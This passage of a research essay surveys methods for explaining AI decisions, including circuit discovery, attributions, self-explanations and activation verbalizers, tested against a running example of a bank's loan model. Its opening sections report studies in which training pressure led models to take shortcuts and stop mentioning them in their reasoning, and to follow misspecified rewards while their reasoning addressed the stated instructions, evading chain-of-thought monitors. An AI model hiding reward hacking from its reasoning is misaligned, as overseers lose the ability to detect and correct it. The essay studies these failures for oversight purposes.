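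Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would have shown a steep improvement even though the model's conduct got worse.

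The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic also mistakenly exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in about 8% of training episodes, in at least its second incident of the kind. That doesn't prove that the model learned to hide anything, but it gives us less reason to assume that it didn't.

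A model's reasoning can become misleading even if training doesn't score it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the final answer and contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and received a higher reward for favouring Gemini's over Claude's. In the third, the reward went to code that passed some but not all of the tests.

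The models did what the incorrect rewards favored in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for copies trained with correct rewards. Their reasoning mostly addressed the task as stated. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it. A second language model, given the instructions and the reasoning but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the violations.

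Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer from past answers and their rewards what the training actually favoured, then added that description to the prompt during further training. They kept a description only if it helped an untrained model get more reward, which is some evidence that it was correct. Monitoring improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model now wrote in its reasoning that it needed to write faulty code.

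### How the two kinds of explanation fail

When someone tries to influence a computed explanation, the formula doesn't change. The distortion comes from the model, the inputs, the settings or the conclusion a reader draws, and an examiner who gains control of these can run the same formula again and compare the results. In Google's run, by contrast, the same weights took the shortcuts and wrote the reasoning, so the penalty changed the model that produced the explanation. Running that model again with identical settings would only produce the same reasoning, which doesn't mention the shortcuts.

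Premise 5 is therefore right that training can distort a generated explanation. But a computed explanation avoids this problem only as long as nobody trains the target model against it. If the bank penalised its model for every high SHAP score on postcode, the model might learn to rely on some other detail that reveals where an applicant lives. The postcode scores would then fall, but the refusals would stay much the same.

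An advantage of written reasoning is that it often contains statements a reader can compare with the model's conduct. In the word-limit task, anyone who counted the words in the answers would have caught every violation, whatever the reasoning was about. The preference for Gemini is harder to catch, because a single verdict in its favour doesn't look biased and the pattern appears only over a long series. The regulator has the same difficulty with postcodes. She can't settle her suspicion from one refusal, however the bank explains it, but she might from several hundred decisions about people with nearly identical finances and different addresses.

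## Automated circuit discovery and the descriptions attached to circuits

The regulator might learn from several hundred decisions that the bank's model treats similar people differently depending on their postcode, but she would not learn which parts of the model are responsible. Circuit discovery is supposed to find those parts. If premise 2 holds for circuits, two analysts who search the same model will find the same circuits. If premise 4 holds, whatever they report about those circuits comes from the model.

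### How a circuit search works

Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "Anna and Tom were at the station. Tom gave the ticket to" and should continue with "Anna". The studies search for the connections in the model that are responsible for this answer.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Anna" to "Tom".
2. Run it on a changed prompt, such as one in which a third person hands over the ticket, and store the value that each connection carries.
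3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the value on one connection with the stored one. The change in the model's preference is that connection's effect.
4. Repeat this for every connection and every prompt in a dataset, and average the effects.
5. Keep the connections whose average effect passes a threshold.

Statisticians call the quantity in step 3 an indirect effect:

*S* = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

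Here *x* is the original prompt, *x*′ is the changed one, and *M*(*x*) is the connection's value when the model runs on *x*. *Y*(*x*, *m*) is the model's output on *x* when the connection's value is set to *m*. The analyst has to choose the changed prompt, which plays the same role as the baseline in SHAP.

Suppose that only two connections in the bank's model matter, one carrying late payments (*a*) and one carrying debt (*b*), and that the score is *a* + *b* − *ab*. The original applicant has both faults, and the changed input is an applicant with neither. Either fault is enough for a refusal, so replacing the value on just one connection leaves the score at 1, and each connection has a measured effect of zero. A search that measures one connection at a time would drop both and return an empty circuit.

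ACDC, an automated method from 2023, tests connections one at a time, and any connection it removes stays out during later tests. If it tested the late-payments connection first, it would remove it, because that changes nothing, and then keep the debt connection, because the score would otherwise fall to 0. If it tested debt first, it would keep late payments instead. The two resulting circuits share no connections, yet each reproduces the refusal perfectly. Real language models can have similar backups. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe how, when researchers disable important attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, other heads compensate.

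Exact measurement is slow because it takes two runs for each connection on each prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections on 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects for a prompt from two ordinary runs and one that computes gradients. It multiplies each connection's gradient by the difference between the connection's values on the two prompts. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the prompts, as integrated gradients does. For the refused applicant, EAP estimates an effect of zero for both connections, while EAP-IG estimates an effect of magnitude 0.5 for each. EAP-IG is meant to approximate the exact effect, but here its estimate differs from the exact effect and is more useful.

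### The same search on resampled data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. For each model and task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each.

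The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. When the researchers generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones, the overlap was about 0.80. Rewording the prompts therefore changed the circuits less than redrawing them did, although the comparison is uneven because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task.

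Some of this variation is in the model. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly on GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but the threshold in step 5 magnifies what remains. If two connections have nearly equal averages, changing a few prompts can put one in the circuit and leave the other out.

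Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-trained Llama, one circuit for the year task had an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit across seven configurations. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. For indirect object identification, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared connection out of 14.

The second figure is weaker evidence than the first because it comes from comparing two bad explanations. The circuits for indirect object identification gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts. The circuits for the year task differed from the full model on only about 20% of prompts and still had almost nothing in common.

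Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report how much their circuits overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and the average for their own circuits is well below it.

### Better estimates and different wordings

Premise 2 could still hold if the instability came from poor estimates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show that some of it does. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step between the prompts the same weight, even if the value on the connection changes little in some steps and a lot in others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the value changed at that step.

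This can change which connections a search keeps. Suppose an output is the sum of two branches whose values change as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The first branch carries *t*² and squares it, so it adds 1 to the output. The second carries *t* and multiplies it by 0.9, so it adds 0.9. CEAP scores the branches at exactly 1 and 0.9, but EAP-IG scores them at 0.67 and 0.9, which puts the less important branch first. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scores always rank the branches correctly for sums of this kind. In their experiments, circuits found with CEAP on different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

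The effect of rewording was harder to fix. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across templates, or sentence patterns. In GPT-2 small, the templates for the verb task fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues measured after paraphrasing doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because their circuits were averages over whole datasets, which can hide such groups, and they left out the verb task.

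If the model really uses different parts for two wordings, both circuits are correct, and better estimates will still give two circuits. An analyst who finds a circuit for "three late payments" can't assume that it also covers "paid late on three occasions". In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

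They also argue that a circuit can get a bad faithfulness score even when its output changes by nearly the same amount as the full model's. Researchers often calculate this score by dividing the change in the circuit's output between the two prompts by the change in the full model's output, so a perfect circuit scores 1. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, even though the changes differ by only 0.2. The worst scores in their experiments mostly came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed.

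Other searches have given stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between three runs that used different examples. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, had overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds in all twelve combinations of model and task. The toolkit's circuits were lists of components, and a model has far fewer components than connections, so high overlap is easier to reach. The same circuits also scored very differently depending on the test. All twelve scored at least 0.91 when the rest of the model was filled in with values from another prompt, but between 0.24 and 1.00 when the rest was set to zero.

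Whether instability matters depends on how the circuit will be used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE features and combines them into a direction that, when added to a model's activations, reduces an unwanted behaviour. Circuits for sycophancy (flattering agreement) built from two samples of the data had an overlap of 0.58, but the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. An engineer who only wants to reduce sycophancy can therefore use either circuit, while a regulator who wants to know which connections cause it has two partly different answers.

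### Networks with many perfect circuits

Enough data and better estimates could in principle remove the sampling noise, but they could not remove a lack of identifiability, the problem Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

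They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or", accepting a reading only if it fitted the neurons' activity on every input. Each circuit had 536 acceptable readings on average. They also worked in the other direction, from procedure to network. "Exclusive or" can be worked out in more than one way, for instance as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two step-by-step procedures for it and looked for places in the network that might carry out each one. Both procedures passed every causal test, in 159 places altogether.

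More data could not single out one of the 85 circuits, because "exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs and the circuits got all four right. Some of them may differ only by a connection that does nothing, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The number of readings fell when the researchers trained a network on several logical operations at once. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer competing readings than these results suggest, but nobody can count the circuits in a language model.

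Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to regard several explanations as harmless if each predicts what the network does. This position suits an engineer better than the refused applicant, because the circuit with only the debt connection and the circuit with only the late-payments connection both predict her refusal but predict opposite outcomes if she paid off her debts.

As with the auditor's four rules, stability does not show that only one explanation fits. ACDC will return the debt circuit every time if it always tries the late-payments connection first. Circuits may also vary between samples only because the samples are small. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues describe the results in their 2026 paper as consistent with non-identifiability, not as proof of it.

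### From a circuit to a regulatory filing

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers, among other things, the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who used a circuit to describe that logic would file the same statement. The study tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and varied seven analysis choices, including the search method, the changed prompt, the metric and the threshold. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

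One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components take part. Mahale did not let a language model write the statements, because variation from the language model would have mixed with variation among the circuits.

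The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations of settings, drawn at random, lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of combinations and *n*ᵢ is the number that led to statement *i*. If six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", *F* = 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53. Mahale's filing criterion uses the share of the most common statement, here 60%. A statement is fit to file at tolerance α if that share is at least 1 − α, so at a tolerance of 20% these analysts would need eight out of ten.

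| Circuits compared | Content of the statement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% |
| Same metric | Layers and size | 59.4% |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | Layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | Layers only | 38.2% |

The most common statement had a share of 41%, far below the 80% that the loosest tolerance requires. It attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The second most common, with 28%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. An official who received both filings could not treat them as versions of the same account.

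However, 73.2% exaggerates the problem. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so many pairs differed mainly because one threshold let in far more connections than another. The 27.1% is more informative because it comes from comparing circuits of equal size, and only on which layers they point to. It is also an average over very different cases. The statement never changed when circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, probably because circuits that large include most of the model's components whatever the settings.

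The circuits disagreed less than random circuits of the same size, so they contain some information about the model. SAE label scores often lacked this comparison. Without matching for size, Mahale would have reached the opposite conclusion, because the random circuits looked more stable when all sizes were pooled. A large random circuit touches every component and can produce only one statement.

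The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The surviving circuits are also an uneven sample. Just over half used comprehensiveness as their metric, because most circuits that used the other metrics were rejected. Hsia and colleagues had shown how to inflate comprehensiveness.

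Premise 2 fails here for the same reason as with attributions. The question being answered changes somewhat with the settings, and the statement in the filing doesn't specify which question the analyst asked. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4%, so a rule that fixed only one setting would not have solved the filing's problem.

The criterion tests agreement, not truth, so a program that wrote "early layers" for every circuit would pass. The bank could also make the criterion easier to pass by declaring only a narrow range of settings defensible, although Mahale wants a citation for each option. Failing the criterion is therefore a good reason to reject a filing, but if a filing passes, the regulator would still have to check whether the statement is correct.

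### Whether different circuits compute different things

Two circuits that share few connections might still perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contained a string of unrelated words, some filler, and the start of the string again, and the model had to supply the next word. The researchers varied how common the words were in the model's training data and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

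The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, pairs of circuits found with different samples of equally common words had an average overlap of only 0.385. Yet a circuit found with one sample worked almost exactly as well on the others. Connections that ACDC had selected only for rare words, or only for common ones, improved performance on the other words nearly as much as on the words they were selected for. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five word conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

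The researchers ran a more direct test by swapping internal activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, so the later layers could use activations from either kind of prompt. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to use two separate rules, and the method found the separate circuits. They conclude that ACDC picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits.

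If so, Mahale's analysts might have been describing a single mechanism in different words. Mahale replies with a measurement of whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Any two agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits that are each right on a certain share of prompts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Mahale's kappa was 0.015, which means that chance alone would have produced about 59.7%. The circuits were right about equally often, but on different prompts.

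Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% in the four larger models. Their circuits were right about 90% of the time, and two unrelated circuits with that accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. The agreement figure therefore does little to contradict or support their case, which rests on the transfer and swapping tests.

Mahale's kappa shows that the circuits make different mistakes, but this is not decisive either, because two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could do that if each lacked a different piece. Many of the circuits were certainly incomplete, since the smallest were right only about half the time. Mahale's search methods came from the EAP family, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits as small as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

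The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method, while Mahale changed the method. It may well be that a good search finds interchangeable circuits and that a range of defensible searches includes many poor ones. For a filing, the sensible response to both results is to run the search repeatedly and report the connections that most runs select, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

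They also warn that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on how testers isolate it. A strict test keeps only the selected connections, while the lenient test used in many studies keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In the largest Pythia model, the lenient test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five word conditions by 85 percentage points, which would have made a very incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

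### Who says what the circuit does

So far, the descriptions attached to circuits have covered only layers and size. The applicant wants to know what the connections do, and premise 4 is harder to defend when somebody has to describe that.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe the components of known circuits. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments such as replacing the component's output with its output on another prompt, and revised the hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls on average. A simpler system gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass. The researchers compared both systems' descriptions with published ones from six circuit analyses, using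 GPT-5 to judge how well they matched.

Both systems came fairly close to the human experts, and the agent did about as well as the one-pass system. But the researchers found reasons to doubt the comparison, including one that concerned the human answers. An earlier paper had called an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it draws information from the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

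That is often enough to explain how the label came about, and the head may behave more regularly on the original task. But as a general description, the label is wrong more often than it is right. People wrote it after careful experiments with fixed procedures, so the error did not come from a language model's hallucination.

Another problem was that Claude could draw on its memory of published work. When the researchers asked what it knew about the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their published functions. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To test whether Claude was using the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't fully explain Claude's accuracy.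 Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the scrambled results.

A test that needs no published answer would avoid both problems. Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the weights of two attention heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's predictions should hardly change. They used the size of the change as the distance between heads to calculate a silhouette score, which is close to 1 if heads in the same group are much more alike than heads in different groups, and negative if many heads would fit better in another group.

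On the five tasks tested this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent had found some real structure, though less than the experts, whose scores were modest. The test checks only the grouping, so if two interchangeable heads both carry late payments and the agent describes both as carrying postcodes, it will score as high as if it had described them correctly.

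### Agents tested on circuits with known functions

To check descriptions of circuits, researchers need circuits whose functions they already know. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 of them for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Each comes from a short program, such as one that counts symbols or sorts a list. Software converts the program into a small network resembling a language model, and further training makes the network's weights look more natural without changing what each component does. The 163 components therefore have known functions, and the tasks are too obscure for an agent to know the answers from published papers.

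An agent called HyVE observes a component, forms a hypothesis about what it does and tests the hypothesis by intervening on the component. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. The best model at sorting components into five general roles was right 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best at working out the overall task scored 83%. Descriptions of what individual components do were much weaker, with average scores of 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

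The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed to test them properly. For example, an agent studying a circuit that detected spam keywords guessed that one component combined information from earlier words. The component actually recognised each keyword separately, and the agent's planned experiment did not test its guess. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

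Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the overall task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. Those four answers may have been right about the task, but they contained no evidence about the circuit, and a reader could not have known this from the text of the answers.

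Methods that described small artificial networks well did not reliably do so on a language model. Llama-3-8B uses a circuit of ten components to add three numbers. Human judges accepted eight of the descriptions of these components written with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six of those written with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as a cause because the component's activity matched the answer, even where interventions showed that the component made little difference.

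### Where the fixed procedure ends

A fixed procedure can produce some descriptions without using a language model to write them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method for describing the features of transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding an activation. WeightLens uses the weights to find tokens with an unusually strong connection to a feature, runs each token through the model on its own, and lists those that activate the feature as its description.

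For features that respond to particular words, these lists did at least as well as descriptions by a language model. But many features depend on context, which a list of single words can't capture. For those, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, which computes which parts of a text activated the feature and gives them as evidence to a language model, which then describes what the examples have in common.

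Someone still has to interpret a computed list. If WeightLens returned "late", "overdue" and "arrears" for a feature in the bank's model, one analyst might label the feature "missed payments" and another "money owed". Mahale's program avoids such judgements by using fixed rules to turn the circuit into a statement, but this works only because the statement is limited to layers and size, from which the applicant can learn nothing about her loan.

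Premise 4 is therefore true of the list of connections and their measured effects, but not of most sentences people write about them. Suppose every analyst examining the bank's model found the same 200 connections, including several from the words "three late payments". One analyst writes that these carry her payment record, and another that they carry the number three. Both descriptions fit the circuit. To choose between them, an analyst has to give the model an application with three previous employers and no late payments, and see whether those connections still make a refusal more likely.

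## How generated explanations do on the same tests

An application with three previous employers would also test a sentence that the model wrote about itself, such as "I refused her because of her late payments". If Premise 5 is right that generated explanations lack the virtues of computed ones, such sentences should often fail. But computed explanations also turned out to be unstable, and some hardly depended on what the model had learned. These tests would support preferring computed explanations only if generated ones did worse on comparable tests.

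### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. Suppose an observer knows that the bank's model refused the applicant and must predict its decision if she had been in her job for eight years. Based on the model's rationale about her short time in the job, the observer would expect approval, but the model would refuse her again. An observer who read "clearing one fault will not help you, clearing both will" would correctly predict the effect of clearing her debts.

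Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the target model's answer and a changed version of the question. It guesses the target's new answer twice, first without the target's explanation and then with it. The score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and *A*₁ is the share with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has supplied 10 of the 30 missing points and scores one third. A negative score means that the explanations misled the predictor on balance.

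The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the second question came from a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The average score was 6% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes.

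Some errors were unavoidable because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Predictors given the models' actual explanations scored about 35%, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

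Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, so these scores need a baseline, as circuits and SAEs needed a comparison with random networks. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including a fall from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family.

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Even the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning trace to copy from, had a small advantage. This counts against Sarkar's view that such explanations can't reflect how the model works. However, explanations from another model provided about nine tenths of the benefit. A helpful self-explanation may therefore mostly describe what would lead any capable model to the same answer.

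### Self-explanations against attributions

Simulatability also allows a direct comparison between generated and computed explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The computed explanations came from a method that alters the passage and scores its sentences or words by their influence on the answer. A fixed template turned the highest-scoring ones into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions as a range across the three models.

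| Explanation | Origin | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Generated | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Top sentence, in a template | Computed | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Top sentence and its top words, in a template | Computed | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | Generated | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | Both | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Top word, in a template | Computed | −1.1 to 0.6 |

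Knowing whether an explanation was computed or generated would not have helped anyone guess this order. The low score of the reworded attributions counts against the proposal that banks should have a language model narrate attribution rankings. The rewriter received the evidence the attribution method had selected and instructions to add nothing, but its fluent sentences were of little use to the predictor.

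Part of the traces' lead comes from information about the passage. Llama's traces added 18.2 points on average when the predictor used them to guess the other models' answers, compared with 24.0 when it guessed Llama's own. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama.

Computed explanations did better in a study of entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' camera listings, describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to make these decisions and score how much each part of the records mattered. They set the temperature to zero, and the results varied little between runs.

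Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. With two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put a given pair of features in the same order only about two thirds of the time, and ChatGPT-5 did so about four fifths of the time. Chance would give half. The models' scores for whole fields, such as the product name, also had almost no relation to their scores for the words in those fields.

To test whether the scores described the model accurately, the researchers removed the highest-scoring features step by step and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. For whole fields, the models' own scores got average results of 0.15 to 0.32 on this test, where lower is better, and the computed scores got 0.03 to 0.09. The researchers also asked for changes to the records that would reverse the decision. When the changes were to individual words, the models' suggestions worked 62% to 78% of the time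 on average, while those from CERTA, a computed method, always worked.

CERTA could hardly have failed this test, because it copies values from another record until the model's decision changes, so any change it proposes has already worked. A language model that tested its suggestions and offered only the ones that worked would also get a perfect score. The removal test likewise favours methods that alter features and measure the effect on the output. The results are a good reason to prefer explanations that have been checked against the model, but they are weaker evidence that a fixed procedure proposes better explanations than a language model does.

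The same study combines the two kinds of explanation in a hybrid method, Ellmer. It collects the features that appear most often in a model's explanations under three different prompts, then runs the computed method on those features alone. The results were nearly as good as those of the full computed method and took up to ten times less computation. The models' explanations were therefore useful for choosing which features to test, even though they were unreliable as final answers.

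The most worrying result for an overseer is that, with two of the three prompts, Claude's scores were far less faithful when its decision was wrong than when it was right. The computed explanations were about equally faithful in both cases.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which delete or alter parts of the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. These tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. None of these assumptions holds for language models. Their answers can vary between runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may still report a sentiment after a tester has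 deleted every word that expresses one.

The third assumption fails for the refused applicant. Either fault in her application was enough for a refusal, so she would still have been refused without her debts. A deletion test would therefore reject the true explanation "her debts alone were enough". This objection applies just as much to computed explanations, since LIME and SHAP also work by altering the input, so it doesn't support premise 5.

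Simulatability avoids some of these problems. Mayne and colleagues took most of their changed questions from real records, which makes unnatural inputs less likely, and estimated how much of the error came from inconsistent answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability separately because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They propose also asking whether a self-explanation helps people make better decisions. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires some test of faithfulness.

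Developers can also train models to explain themselves more faithfully. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's prediction, then trained the model to name that word. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word reversed the prediction. On a sentiment task with short texts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 14% to 25.5% for one with 13 billion.

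Even the words the attribution method chose reversed the prediction only 30% to 34% of the time, because one word seldom decides the sentiment of a text. The training sometimes made explanations worse on other tasks, and the models were small and old. Still, models that learned to name influential words also got better at rewriting a sentence to change the prediction, which suggests they had learned more than a format.

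### What a verbalizer adds to the input text

Verbalizers may not avoid the problems of self-explanation, even though they read the target model's activations. A verbalizer that outputs "repeated missed payments" may only be repeating the application, which the bank already has. If someone asks it whether the applicant is a bad risk, it may recover the late payments from the activation and then generate its own assessment of people who pay late.

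Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, separated these possibilities. They call information privileged if someone can get it only by inspecting the model's internals. They tested two verbalizers on common benchmarks, which ask questions such as which currency a country uses. One, LIT, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model that has had no further training and lets the model continue the text. For comparison, they gave a model the input text and the question but no activations.

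On Llama 3, the model given only the text and LIT both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these benchmarks without any privileged information. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary language model given the reconstruction did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks.

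These results don't show whether verbalizers can report privileged information when a task requires it. To test this, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and taught these facts to the target model but not to the verbalizer. When the people and their attributes were entirely made up, both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model, so the target model's activations could not contain them. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations would have scored zero. LIT used its own knowledge and gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

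This is direct evidence for the worry behind premise 4, that a language model may add things the target model doesn't contain. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and earlier verbalizers, so newer verbalizers may do better. Li and colleagues suggest testing a verbalizer on questions that it and the target model answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activation, it has probably read something from the activation.

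### Activation oracles

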